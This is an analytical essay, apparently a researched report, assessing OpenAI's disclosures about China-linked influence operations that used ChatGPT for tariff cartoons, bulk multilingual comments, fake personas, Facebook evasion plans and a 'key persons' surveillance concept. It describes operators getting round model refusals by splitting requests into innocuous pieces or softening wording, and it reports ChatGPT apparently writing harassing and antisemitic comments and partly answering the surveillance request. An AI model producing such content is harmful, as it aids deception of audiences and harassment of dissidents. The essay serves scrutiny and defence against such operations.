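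The operators specified that the cartoons should show only President Trump, with no imagery of China or its leader, Xi Jinping. Axios gives the fullest description of one cartoon, in which Trump, wearing American-flag pants with the words "America First", swings a mallet marked "Tech Dominance" into a wall that reads "Global Future". The drawing depends heavily on its labels, and the metaphor is a little muddled because a wall usually represents an obstacle and Trump is known for wanting to build one.

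Reuters' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026) describes another cartoon, in which Trump saws apart the ladder he is standing on. It is a better joke than the mallet cartoon because it needs no caption. The mallet cartoon shows a threat to everyone else's future, but here Trump is about to hurt himself, which is closer to what American opponents of the tariffs were already arguing.

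OpenAI did not explain why the operators wanted China left out. One likely reason is disguise, since a cartoon of Trump alone could pass for the work of an American critic, while a dignified Xi beside him would make people wonder who had drawn it. The operators may also have been protecting themselves, especially if they worked for the police or a company that sells to them. Cartoons of Xi are politically risky in China, and an image generator can produce an unflattering likeness by accident.

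Whatever the reason, the instruction removed one side of the dispute. Ma (2025) reported in Fortune on 10 October that Trump announced the additional 100% tariff and limits on software exports after China had restricted its rare earth exports. CyberScoop pointed out that Xi has used tariffs too. Readers don't expect political cartoons to be balanced, but these omitted the government that the operators were trying to help, and the accounts that posted them hid that interest.

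### Bulk comments in several languages

The operators often requested comments in bulk, specifying the number, a short character limit and a colloquial tone. OpenAI did not publish the quantities. Such requests suit a "water army", which needs many slightly different remarks for many accounts. Short, casual comments also make it hard for readers to notice that the author is not a native speaker.

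The operators asked for content in English, Italian, Japanese and Traditional Chinese, the last for readers in Taiwan. Much of it accused the United States of isolationism, "hegemonism" and betraying its allies for profit. The first two charges are in tension, since one is about withdrawing from the world and the other about dominating it. The betrayal charge suited these audiences better, because Italy and Japan are American allies and Taiwan relies on American support against China.

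The cluster also generated articles and large batches of Chinese-language comments on subjects that had little to do with tariffs. These articles and comments favored the PRC, attacked the United States and Israel, and harassed Chinese dissidents. Some repeated an old antisemitic conspiracy theory about Jewish money and public opinion. Reuters reports that the operators wanted Chinese comments for the comment sections of Chinese-language articles.

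The name "Tech and Tariffs" is slightly misleading, because the same accounts also wrote about Israel, insulted dissidents and asked for help designing a system to monitor public opinion. They look more like a general propaganda office than a team assigned to trade policy.

OpenAI matched English comments and cartoons from the operation with posts on X and printed screenshots of them. It showed no comparable match for the Italian or Japanese text, the antisemitic comments, or comments under news articles. It classed the operation as active on only one platform. The requests show which audiences the operators wanted to reach, but not whether the comments reached those audiences.

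### Fake victims of a ChatGPT breach

In late 2025, the X accounts posted variations on one story, claiming that their supposed owners' ChatGPT data had been exposed and that the leak had harmed their lives. OpenAI called the allegations "entirely false", and Nimmo told reporters that the breach "never happened", as CyberScoop reported.

A real but much smaller incident did occur in the same period, though OpenAI's threat report does not mention it. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), published on 26 November, disclosed that an attacker had stolen data from Mixpanel, which supplied OpenAI with web analytics. The stolen data could include names, email addresses and approximate locations. The theft mainly affected users of OpenAI's platform for software developers, but on 19 December OpenAI clarified that it had also affected "a limited number of ChatGPT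 users". The attacker did not get into OpenAI's own systems, and no chats or passwords leaked.

If OpenAI is right about the accounts, the posts still described harm to people who did not exist. But the incident makes "entirely false" slightly too broad as a reply to the general claim that someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data. The posters may also have been exaggerating a real news story, much as Data Center Bandwagon attached itself to a real auction. No source connects the fake accounts with Mixpanel, and OpenAI has not published the date of the first post, which would show whether a connection is possible.

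None of the accounts in this set appears to have posted text written by ChatGPT, so OpenAI could not trace the breach claims to a user's prompt the way it could with the cartoons. It had to rely on the accounts' behavior on X, which outsiders could in principle have observed too.

OpenAI's broadest observation is that the breach accounts repeatedly interacted with the Tech and Tariffs accounts and amplified them. This is stronger evidence of a connection than it might be for popular accounts, because few strangers come across a new account with hardly any followers, and fewer do so repeatedly. OpenAI gave no number for these interactions, so it is hard to say how unusual the pattern was.

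In one case that OpenAI described in detail, a ChatGPT account in the Tech and Tariffs cluster generated a post alleging that US intelligence agencies had hacked mobile networks. After the post appeared on X, accounts from the breach set reposted it, and OpenAI shows one of them also complaining that its ChatGPT data had been exposed. The evidence that the post came from the cluster is strong, because OpenAI could see ChatGPT produce the text. The reposts are only moderately strong evidence of a link between the cluster and the breach set. A repost shows that whoever ran the account found the post and chose to spread it, or that someone paid for the repost. Companies that sell fake engagement can use the same accounts to promote posts for several customers who may not know each other.

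The quote-posts, which share another user's post with a comment added, are more persuasive evidence. On one occasion, accounts from both sets quoted the same post by an unrelated, verified user within a few hours of each other. OpenAI checked every account that had quoted the post and judged all of them inauthentic. If the accounts had found the post independently because it was popular, some real people should have quoted it too. Their absence suggests that somebody directed the accounts to it.

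This is a single episode, and OpenAI did not say how many accounts took part. The pattern would be much harder to explain without coordination if it involved forty accounts rather than four. The finding also depends on OpenAI's ability to recognize inauthentic accounts. If OpenAI counted quoting this post as a sign of inauthenticity, the argument would be partly circular.

The accounts that quoted the post were also all created in late 2025, had few or no followers, and had posted only a few times when the breach claims were circulating. These similarities are weak evidence of a common operator. Many people join X in any three-month period, and most new accounts start with few followers, as do the fake accounts that spammers create for other purposes. Creation on the same day, or in the same hour, would have been much stronger evidence.

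X appears to have suspended all of these accounts independently of OpenAI's assessment. The suspensions are the only outside evidence for OpenAI's findings, and they support its judgement that the accounts were inauthentic. They do not show that one group ran all the accounts, because X might have suspended them for ordinary spam.

The evidence reasonably supports OpenAI's conclusion that the breach accounts were probably part of the same X network as the accounts posting the cartoons. It does not establish that the ChatGPT users also invented the breach claim. The people who did could have been colleagues with a separate assignment, or other customers of the same supplier of fake accounts.

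### The Marcos video and Operation "Nine-emdash Line"

The overlap with Nine-emdash Line is even weaker. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) described a small network that used ChatGPT to write posts about territorial disputes in the South China Sea, Philippine politics and Hong Kong's pro-democracy activists. OpenAI took the name from the "nine-dash line", which China uses to mark its claim to most of that sea, and from the em dashes in the operation's posts.

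The shared image of President Marcos supposedly shows him taking drugs. A Nine-emdash Line account had posted it as a video, and the account with the Trump cartoon posted it inside another cartoon. OpenAI does not treat the overlap as proof of a connection, but thinks it adds to the impression that Chinese operations reinforce one another on X.

OpenAI's own earlier findings give good reason for doubt. ChatGPT had not produced the video, and the Philippine government had already denounced it as a deepfake or a digitally altered recording. The footage was therefore public and well known before OpenAI wrote about Nine-emdash Line, and anyone hostile to Marcos could have copied it. OpenAI also reported that Nine-emdash Line, like other Chinese networks, reused images and videos from past operations.

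Even a firm link between the Trump cartoons and Nine-emdash Line would not have tied the cartoons to Spamouflage, because Nine-emdash Line only resembled Spamouflage and OpenAI found no technical connection between the two. Tracing the cartoons to Spamouflage this way would depend on two separate resemblances.

### The rare-earth precedent

Because the fake victims attacked OpenAI by name, the company looked for earlier cases of Chinese networks attacking private firms. It chose a 2022 campaign against rare-earth producers, which the cybersecurity company Mandiant and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) had investigated at about the same time. Mandiant calls the network Dragonbridge, but it is also known as Spamouflage.

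The main target was Lynas, an Australian company that refines rare earths in Malaysia and was planning a plant in Texas. *The CCP's information campaign targeting rare earths and Australian company Lynas* (Zhang, 2022) reports ASPI's findings that fake accounts falsely accused Lynas of pollution, called for a boycott and warned investors off its shares. The accounts replied within days to every tweet with the hashtag #Lynas, and sometimes attacked Mark Lynas, an environmental writer with no connection to the company. Zhang has the same name as the OpenAI investigator who spoke with Nimmo in June 2026 and may well be the same person. If so, the comparison is partly the investigator citing his own earlier work.

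Some of the network's accounts posed as Texans, and Mandiant found that the network had also posted in a Facebook group whose members already opposed Lynas. According to Industrial Cyber's *Chinese hackers use Dragonbridge campaign to target rare earth mining companies*, the network then attacked the Canadian firm Appia after Appia announced a discovery on 1 June 2022, and USA Rare Earth after that company announced plans for a plant in Oklahoma on 9 June.

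OpenAI wrote that ASPI and Mandiant had both assessed the campaign as an attempt to harm the reputations of China's competitors. That summary is fair but omits some of their hedging. Mandiant's *Pro-PRC DRAGONBRIDGE influence campaign targets Australian Rare Earths mining company* (2022) presented the motive as something its experts "believe". Zhang wrote in one place that the campaign "presumably" sought to damage Lynas, but elsewhere stated as fact that its purpose was to protect China's dominance. The two organizations also differed on who was responsible. ASPI said the Chinese Communist Party backed the network, while Mandiant said it lacked the data to name a specific known actor, according to Siddiqui's *Pro-China digital campaign targets mining firms* (2022).

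As in the earlier campaign, the breach claims came from fake accounts that posed as ordinary members of the public and accused a private company of harming them. Both targeted a company in an industry that Beijing considers strategic. Mandiant had predicted that similar campaigns might follow against other industries.

But China's competitive position differed between the two industries. It dominated the supply of rare earths, and each new plant abroad threatened that position directly. In AI, as OpenAI acknowledges, the United States is ahead, so damaging a US rival might still help Chinese companies but would not protect a near-monopoly. The accusations also differed in origin. Malaysian residents had raised sincere concerns about the Lynas refinery in 2019, and the network mixed these with falsehoods and photographs of unrelated illnesses. The breach story had no comparable public movement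 behind it.

Investigators also published stronger evidence of coordination in 2022. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Threat Actor Targets Rare Earth Mining Companies in North America, Australia* lists the signs that Mandiant found, including accounts created in clusters, seemingly random strings of numbers in their names, and profile photographs taken from elsewhere online. Some accounts also posted the same inspirational quotes and the same remarks about sport or travel. These matching posts are useful evidence because they have no political purpose. Two sincere opponents of a refinery might share an article about it, but they are unlikely to post the same travel tips. OpenAI reported no similar signs among the breach accounts.

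Zhang inferred from the 2022 campaign's customized images that its operators had their own graphic design team. The Tech and Tariffs operators could instead get a cartoon by describing it to ChatGPT.

### What the timing can show about motive

OpenAI cites the timing of the breach claims as evidence for the comparison, though Business Insider applied part of the argument to the cartoons. OpenAI mentions the tariff announcement but considers the Fourth Plenary Session more important, because it produced the recommendations behind the new Five-Year Plan and its emphasis on AI. The previous plan, published in 2021, singled out high-end rare-earth materials, and the attacks on Lynas came the next year.

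The tariff could plausibly have prompted the cartoons about tariffs, but it explains the breach claims less well, since they had nothing to do with trade. About three weeks after the announcement, the South China Morning Post reported that Washington was halting the plan following a deal between Trump and Xi. If the announcement had set off the cartoons, their number might have fallen in November, but OpenAI published no weekly counts to check this against.

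Chinese operators were also interested in tariffs well before October. In a June 2025 case study, OpenAI (2025) described accounts of Chinese origin that mainly generated comments on tariffs, some supportive and some critical. More tariff comments that autumn are therefore unsurprising, though the decision to take only one side may need explaining.

The science and technology passage in Xinhua's *Communique of the Fourth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2025) calls for self-reliance and breakthroughs in core technologies but does not name AI. The full recommendations became public only on 28 October, five days after the session closed, according to Xinhua's *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025). A contractor or local police officer reacting to the published text could not have started before then. OpenAI dates the first breach claims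 only to "late 2025", so they may have come before or after that date.

Even if the breach claims came after the new recommendations, the sequence would prove little. China always has a Five-Year Plan in force, and each plan names many industries. The rare-earth campaign began about a year after the relevant plan, and the breach claims came within weeks or months of the new recommendations. If either gap counts as a match, nearly any attack on a foreign company in an important industry would count as following a plan.

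The 2022 investigators had a better case than OpenAI because they could point to particular announcements by three companies and to hostile posts that followed within days or weeks. Zhang observed that accounts attacking Lynas posted more often after that same company announced a Pentagon contract. A repeated reaction of that kind is hard to attribute to chance. OpenAI can only compare one campaign's approximate starting date with two national events in an eventful autumn.

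Other explanations fit the same dates. OpenAI had exposed Nine-emdash Line in October, and someone in the business may have wanted revenge. Or someone may have seen an opportunity when the Mixpanel theft became news in late November. There is no direct evidence for either, but the dates alone don't show whether one of them or OpenAI's explanation is right. Dated posts could rule some explanations out. For example, a complaint posted in early November could not have been a response to OpenAI's notice about Mixpanel.

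The prompts are better evidence of the motive behind the cartoons and comments than the timing is, because one user explicitly told ChatGPT that the content should benefit the PRC. OpenAI has no similar prompt for the breach claims, which someone apparently wrote without ChatGPT.

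## Fake personas, the Facebook plan and avoiding detection

The operators of Data Center Bandwagon posted as invented people, or personas, whose backgrounds would make their opinions seem natural. In describing an attempt to influence a YouTuber, OpenAI listed personas of US-based Chinese immigrants, workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors. For the posts about electricity bills, OpenAI wrote only that the operators posed as Americans from various backgrounds.

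It is unclear whether the operators presented all six types of persona as Chinese immigrants or only the first. OpenAI later mentions "fabricated US-based and Chinese immigrant personas", which suggests a mixture.

Most of these personas are unremarkable, which is probably why the operators chose them, though OpenAI did not give a reason. A clerk or a student needs no credentials that a suspicious reader could check. An immigrant persona also explains why someone living in America writes in Chinese or uses slightly odd English.

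Fake personas that look like ordinary people can attract followers. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a small network run from Iran whose operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as San Diego and Atlanta. They used these personas to manage political meme accounts on Instagram, and about 79,400 accounts followed at least one account in the network. Meta did not say how many of the followers were real people.

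### Messages for a YouTuber

The operators asked ChatGPT to write messages to a YouTuber that encouraged a former Chinese police officer living in the United States to speak about American policy failures. They wanted the officer to expose America's "dark side" and used the immigrant, student and other personas so the messages would seem to come from ordinary people. OpenAI did not name the YouTuber or the officer, and its wording doesn't rule out that they are the same person.

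Suppose three fake personas, a student, a mother and an investor, write to a YouTube host within a few weeks, asking to hear more about what is wrong with America. The host may decide that the audience wants the subject and make a video about it. The video would reach real subscribers in the host's own words, so a platform searching for inauthentic accounts would have no reason to remove it, even though the demand for it was fake.

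A former Chinese police officer could also be an unusually persuasive critic of the United States, because viewers who distrust Beijing might dismiss a state newspaper's complaints but listen to someone who had left the Chinese police and moved to America. OpenAI's wording implies that the officer had already criticized the country. If so, the operators were encouraging an argument that someone else had started, as they did with data centers.

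Parts of this tactic have precedents, though OpenAI said it appeared to be novel. OpenAI's February threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), shows that the law-enforcement user who planned "cyber special operations" wanted to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The user's draft plan included posing as foreign residents and sending complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts. A later status report claimed that the operation had asked unnamed Japanese influencers for support. OpenAI also cited a 2023 case in which the US Justice Department accused Chinese officers of trying to recruit sympathetic influencers.

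Iranian operators have tried a related approach. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes fake accounts that shared posts by well-known pro-Palestinian users and tagged those users, probably to get them to repost. The Chinese case seems to be new in combining invented immigrants, a real influencer and an effort to draw out more criticism of the United States.

OpenAI reported that the operators asked ChatGPT for the messages, but did not report that they sent them or that the YouTuber replied. Even if the officer had later criticized American policy, it would be hard to show that the messages were the reason.

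### A work report about Facebook

The operators described their ideas for personas in most detail in a work report about Facebook, one of several reports they had ChatGPT write or edit. OpenAI paraphrased the report but did not quote it. The operators wanted personas that seemed real, trustworthy and rooted in daily life. They planned to build "initial account brands" from lifestyle, current-affairs, commentary and professional content. The accounts would interact to spread the operators' chosen narratives while looking like ordinary users who happened to agree.

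The word "initial" suggests that more political messages would follow once the accounts had a history, but OpenAI did not describe a second stage. Current affairs and commentary are already close to politics, so there may have been no clear line between the initial content and the political messages.

Other operators have worked in that order. Meta found a network in France and Spain, probably working for Russians, that attracted an audience with harmless patriotic ads and then put political posts in the same people's feeds. Another network, run from Russia, prepared for Hungary's 2026 election by creating some of its Facebook pages months ahead and posting legitimate news on them. It renamed its dormant pages all at once just before the campaign.

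This patience makes sense because the size of an account's audience can matter much more than the wording of a post, and a fake persona needs time to attract readers even though ChatGPT can write its posts in seconds. In a Russian case, OpenAI saw a user generate seven tweets with a single prompt and found six of them on X. The most successful received more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful received 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

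Advertising is a faster route, and the operators planned to combine Facebook ads with "organic" activity, meaning posts and conversations that spread without payment. They also planned to keep testing topics, formats and audiences. They had studied Facebook's groups, pages, hashtags, advertising tools, recommendation systems and reporting mechanisms. Much of this resembled a marketing agency's work, but the operation also involved invented people and efforts to keep Facebook from noticing them.

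Ads also expose an operation to more scrutiny, because Facebook can review each one and has a record of who paid. Meta says its automated systems block many ads from covert networks before they run, but some get through. In its March report, Meta described a network of 154 Facebook accounts and 23 pages, run from China and aimed at Taiwan, that had spent about $15,000 on ads. About 93,000 accounts followed at least one of the pages.

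The operators of that network claimed that Taiwanese volunteers ran the pages, and invited visitors to submit anonymous complaints about public affairs. They wrote in traditional Chinese and connected through Taiwanese internet addresses, but Meta traced them to China. The network resembles what the Data Center Bandwagon operators wanted to build, although no source connects the two groups.

For Data Center Bandwagon, the Facebook work report is evidence only of a plan. OpenAI has not shown any Facebook persona, page or advertisement that the operators created, and all the social media screenshots in its report come from X. It did write that the cluster's output appeared on multiple platforms. Business Insider's *OpenAI Suspects China-Linked Campaign Tried to Sway Data Center Debate* reported that most posts gained little or no engagement "on X and also Facebook", which implies that at least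 some reached Facebook, but the article gave no example.

Such posts would not be surprising, because an earlier Chinese operation, "Sneer Review", posted ChatGPT-generated comments on Facebook, TikTok, X and Reddit, according to an NPR report carried by KPBS (2025). But Meta's August report, which mainly covers the first half of 2026, includes no Chinese network among its influence-operation cases. Meta may have removed a small network without reporting it, or the operators may have posted very little on Facebook.

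### VPNs, backup accounts and separation

Both clusters reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which route a user's internet traffic through another server so that websites receive that server's address instead of the user's. This can get around a location-based ban, but OpenAI could still read the operators' prompts in Simplified Chinese and the work reports they uploaded.

OpenAI did not explain how the operators connected to social networks. China blocks both X and Facebook, so the operators presumably needed a VPN or something similar to reach those sites too.

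The Facebook report also covered what OpenAI called account safety. The operators wanted backup accounts and wanted to separate the activity of different accounts so that Facebook would not detect coordination. CyberScoop likewise reported that the document discussed ways to evade Meta's detection.

Backup accounts are a common precaution. Meta found that an Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan had created reserve accounts and assigned separate staff and devices to each of its media brands. In the fraud section of its August report, Meta also described about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. It thinks they were probably being kept for later use, since older accounts can look more trustworthy than new ones.

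According to Meta's *Security* page, the company takes down a network of accounts as a whole. A backup account is therefore of little use if Facebook can link it to the account it is supposed to replace.

This conflicts with the part of the operators' plan that called for their accounts to interact and amplify one another, because every reply or share visibly connects two accounts. OpenAI used such interactions to connect the fake ChatGPT-breach victims with the Tech and Tariffs accounts. Operators who avoid these connections lose the appearance of popular support, which is much of the reason for having many accounts.

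They also undermined their own secrecy by giving the plan to ChatGPT, which is run by an American company that investigates influence operations. OpenAI did not say whether the document led to the bans or whether it shared the information with Meta. The two companies exchange leads, and Meta credited OpenAI with information that helped it find a Russian network behind a fake research institute.

### How platforms find coordinated accounts

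Meta looks for what it calls coordinated inauthentic behavior, in which networks of accounts use false identities to mislead people about who runs them. Like X, it removes such accounts because they are deceptive, regardless of what they post.

In its August report, Meta said it had identified the networks through behavioral signals, technical indicators and network analysis. Behavioral signals include the timing of posts. In 2023, according to SecurityWeek, Meta noticed that clusters of Chinese fake accounts were active in a pattern that suggested a daily office schedule. In a more recent case, linked to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria, different accounts posted identical narratives in very quick succession, which suggested that a script was posting them.

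DiResta lists several technical signals that platforms can see but outside researchers cannot, including IP addresses, login patterns and device information. Platforms can also study connections among accounts. A supposed Ohio student's account may look convincing until investigators find that it shares a device with the account of a supposed investor in Texas.

People outside OpenAI must rely on public evidence, which is sometimes enough to identify fake accounts. In *A New Brood*, Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026) studied X accounts whose supposed owners lived in Australia, the United States or the Philippines. From the coordination of the messages and the structure of the text, they concluded that the network very likely originated in China and used a language model. OpenAI said the personas in Nine-emdash Line were easy to identify, partly because they used stock photographs or default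 account names. The Philippine news site Philstar.com independently found some of the accounts.

One shared trait rarely proves that two accounts are connected. Suppose two unconnected accounts have a 1 in 20 chance of sharing each of three independent traits, such as the week they joined. Only 1 pair in 8,000 would share all three by coincidence, but a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so more than 60 million unconnected pairs would still match. Platforms therefore need more evidence, preferably including something that unconnected people would hardly ever share.

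Generative AI removes some of the older clues, such as the same comment pasted into forty accounts, because a model can write forty versions. But the same few people may still be running all forty accounts from the same devices. Meta said that every influence network described in its August report used some form of generative AI, and that behavioral detection remained effective against them.

Meta has an interest in presenting its defenses as effective, and its report would not include any network that AI had helped avoid detection. The company does expect countering influence networks to become harder, with the scale of operations and the speed of adaptation perhaps mattering more than the quality of the content.

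DiResta points out that a platform might be confident from its internal technical evidence that a network operates from China without knowing who runs it or whether the government directs it.

### Short-lived accounts on X

The operators had planned to keep their accounts running for a long time, but TNW reported that each account Linvill recovered from X's suspended data had posted only two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill thought X had probably acted before the accounts could gather any following.

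The accounts were probably new, but TNW's article gives no creation dates. The late-2025 dates that OpenAI published are for accounts in the Tech and Tariffs network. An account with three posts could also be an old one left unused or sold, as the dormant accounts in Pakistan show.

The simplest explanation for the contrast is that the operators meant the patient approach for Facebook and may have treated X accounts as disposable. But OpenAI wrote that the other work reports also mentioned persistent and credible accounts, so it is not clear that the operators wanted such accounts only on Facebook.

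The X accounts had already begun posting about capacity auctions, so they had spent little time, if any, presenting themselves as ordinary people. The operators may still have intended them to last, and X may have caught them early. After three posts, a persona built to last for years can look much like one its owner expects to lose within a week. Linvill's hashtag search would also have missed any accounts still posting about recipes or the weather.

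Cost is another possible explanation. If 200 personas each posted once a day for three months before turning to politics, they would need 18,000 posts, compared with only 600 if each posted three times. ChatGPT could write the text cheaply, but someone would still have to maintain the accounts and answer replies. A contractor might describe the careful version to a client and deliver the cheaper one, particularly if the client counted posts instead of readers. That would fit DiResta's description of most Chinese operations as "spray-and-pray", but there is no evidence of what the client paid for.

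The recovered accounts might also have replaced better ones that X had already removed. Iranian operators made a similar change after Meta took down their network of elaborate personas, which included an American political scientist with a PhD and an Albanian cartoonist. They returned with simpler accounts that mostly posted comments, and focused on speed and volume. This explanation is a guess, because no source reports an earlier, more careful set of Data Center Bandwagon accounts.

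All these explanations assume that the Facebook plan came first, but OpenAI did not say when it was written. If the operators wrote it after January, they may have been responding to the suspensions on X, which would explain their interest in backup accounts and in keeping accounts separate.

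## Other tasks given to ChatGPT and what it refused

According to OpenAI, the operators of Data Center Bandwagon also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social media platforms. They used it to extract usernames from text, add X or YouTube links, remove hyperlinks and format data for worksheets. Operators in both clusters had it edit their work reports.

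### Lists, logins and reports

The small text-processing jobs can be combined to make a list of links. For example, if a worker copies all the comments under a popular post, ChatGPT can extract the commenters' usernames and put X's web address in front of each one, producing profile links ready for a worksheet. The same steps could produce a list of the operators' own accounts or of finished posts to show a client. OpenAI did not say which kind of list the operators were making.

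The login code is more directly tied to the deception, because a script that signs in automatically lets one worker run more accounts. The script may also make the accounts easier to detect, since platforms look for regular login patterns. OpenAI did not report whether the operators ran the code or whether it worked.

Most of this help saved the operators time rather than giving them a new ability. Copying 500 usernames by hand, at ten seconds each, takes about 83 minutes. A spreadsheet formula would do it in moments, so ChatGPT was most useful if nobody in the office could write one. In its October 2025 threat report, OpenAI described this as the usual pattern among the groups it had banned, which were adding AI to their existing methods instead of designing new ones around it. Writing in English may be an exception. Ohlberg found that firms in this trade lack staff who write foreign languages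 well, so ChatGPT may have let the company take on work it would otherwise have done badly or turned down.

OpenAI did not publish a count of prompts by task, so outsiders can't tell what share was office work. It wrote that the Tech and Tariffs operators mostly requested comments and cartoons. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes another Chinese cluster that produced very little for publication and much more for internal use. One of its users drafted what looked like a year-end performance review, claiming credit for phishing emails written for clients in China. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) covered another group of Chinese propagandists who used ChatGPT to write performance reviews for their bosses.

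A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 also used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and this was its main use of the tool, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see the Russian operators create campaign material with its models.

Reports probably matter so much because the people paying for an operation see little else of it. China blocks X, so a provincial official can't easily check what someone posing as an American posted there. A contractor may therefore need good reports more than good posts to win its next contract.

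### Insults aimed at critics abroad

Data Center Bandwagon's second audience was overseas Chinese, and its operators singled out particular people. The best known is Li Ying, or "Teacher Li", a dissident whose X account, @whyyoutouzhele, shares news and videos from people inside China. The operators asked ChatGPT for publicly available information about Li and for short comments insulting him, directed at the account. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him.

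OpenAI did not say how ChatGPT answered the request for information, or whether insults from these operators reached Li's account anyway. The refusal may not have hindered them much, because they routinely wrote in Chinese and could insult a Chinese dissident without help. They would have had more trouble writing a natural-sounding English comment about capacity prices on their own.

OpenAI also named Lu Yiheng, Xu Chi and the X account @SydneyDaddy1 as political commentators whom the operators "attempted to harass". The refusal it reported concerned Li. It did not describe the requests about the other three or ChatGPT's replies, so it is not publicly known whether ChatGPT refused those requests too.

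The last account's name matches "Sydney Daddy", the Mandarin-language YouTube program of Edgar Lu, although OpenAI does not identify who holds the account. When Taipei Times (2022) profiled Lu, the program had 170,000 subscribers. About a fifth of its viewers lived in Australia, and many others in the United States and Canada. Lu called himself center-right, supported many of Trump's policies and said he was not "anti-CCP", though he condemned Beijing's handling of Covid. He had received no direct messages from official Chinese sources, but he worried that someone who supported the government might make an example of him to get a promotion.

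If the operators did mean Lu's account, their choice suggests that a commentator could face harassment for having a large Chinese-speaking audience outside Beijing's control, even without campaigning against the party. OpenAI published no explanation from the operators.

### A system to watch "key persons"

The operators of the Tech and Tariffs cluster also asked ChatGPT to propose a concept for an AI system that would monitor public opinion online. According to OpenAI, the system would automatically collect what the operators considered "harmful" information from the social media posts of "key persons". It would also keep logs, download videos for large-scale analysis of their meaning, and issue risk warnings. Chinese police use a phrase similar to "key persons" for people they keep under special watch, such as persistent petitioners.

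ChatGPT partly answered the request rather than refusing it. Its general answer of about 500 words gave advice on storing and managing data but no ideas for collecting the data for surveillance. The storage advice is available in any database manual and is of little use without a way to collect data, but someone building such a system would still need to store its logs and videos.

The operators may have wanted only a document. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes two comparable users who wanted help with paperwork for monitoring systems but did not ask ChatGPT to do the monitoring. One was promoting a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client, that would scan six platforms, including X, Facebook and TikTok, for political, ethnic and religious content. The other wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn early of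 travel by people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had used either system.

A user in the Peer Review cluster had ChatGPT edit and debug code for a tool designed to analyze posts on X, Facebook and other platforms. According to the operators' sales material, one of the tool's purposes was to find calls for protests about human rights in China and pass them to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI did not see the tool run on its own models, and the model named most often in the code was Llama, an American model that Meta lets anyone download. This was more practical help than writing 500 words about storage, but a request to fix a few lines of code can look routine.

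### Why the power-price comments went through

ChatGPT refused to insult Li and partially answered the surveillance request. The wording of both requests made their purpose fairly clear. A request to abuse a named person is abusive whoever sends it, and a system that collects "harmful" posts by "key persons" is recognizable as surveillance even if the user doesn't mention the police.

The comments about electricity carried no such signal. A consumer group in Maryland might ask for the same comments and comic strips, and fact-checking would not have stopped the request, because the argument was broadly true for PJM's region. The deception came afterwards, when accounts posing as Americans posted the text.

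OpenAI calls this area a "gray zone", where a prompt could be innocent or abusive depending on its context. Its other examples include translating a text, modifying code and creating a website. The problem also arises in computer crime. OpenAI's models refused Russian-speaking users' direct requests for malicious programs, but the users then asked for ordinary-looking pieces of code, which they probably assembled elsewhere. OpenAI's investigators look at whole accounts, so they can ban a user whose individual requests gave the model no reason to refuse.

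Data Center Bandwagon's operators had ChatGPT edit work reports that set out their aims and their plans for Facebook. These routine requests were among the most revealing, since a comic strip about power prices reveals nothing about the person who ordered it. If ChatGPT had refused to edit the reports, OpenAI might have learned less about the operation.

However, ChatGPT apparently wrote at least some of the Tech and Tariffs cluster's Chinese comments harassing dissidents and spreading antisemitic claims, since OpenAI reported no refusal for them. The operators may have worded those requests more mildly than the ones about Li. For example, a request for fifty casual remarks doubting a dissident's motives need not contain an insult. Or the safeguards may have worked unevenly. OpenAI published neither the prompts nor the answers, and it has an obvious interest in reporting its refusals, so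 outsiders can't tell how often ChatGPT refused or how easily the operators got around the safeguards.

### The "cyber special operations" case

OpenAI's February 2026 report shows that a refusal may achieve little when the user has other means. In mid-October 2025, the law-enforcement user asked ChatGPT for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister. The six-part draft included negative comments about her, complaints about the cost of living and efforts to stir up anger over American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

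The report covered five of the six parts, omitting only a plan to spread positive comments about Inner Mongolia. OpenAI found one of the campaign's hashtags on X, on the art site Pixiv and on Blogspot, alongside memes attacking Takaichi. OpenAI's models did not appear to have generated the posts. One Pixiv account had labeled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, which suggests the operators used another company's image generator. The refusal kept ChatGPT out of the planning, but the campaign apparently started within about two weeks.

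In other reports, the user claimed that 300 operators worked on influence operations in one province and that other provinces had equivalent teams, a much larger effort than anything OpenAI found in the June clusters. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes Nimmo calling such operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained". OpenAI could not verify the staff numbers, and people sometimes exaggerate in reports to their superiors. But one update also reported weak engagement. Of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 (about 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments.

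Li was a target in this case too. OpenAI found an X account that had replied nine times to one of his posts in January 2025, with insults and accusations of spying, and then used the anti-Takaichi hashtag in November. The account links the two campaigns in the February case, but links neither to Data Center Bandwagon. Several Chinese operations have targeted Li, and a contractor could choose him without police orders.

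The February reports suggest that short insults can also be used to provoke angry replies, which operators then report to the platform. The user claimed that operators had done this under the posts of another critic, Hui Bo, filing thousands of complaints to X about the replies and creating dozens of accounts that imitated Hui's. When OpenAI looked in late November 2025, X had restricted Hui's real account and the imitations filled the search results, but OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints had caused the restriction. It did not report that Data Center Bandwagon's operators planned anything similar against Li.

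### Why use an American model?

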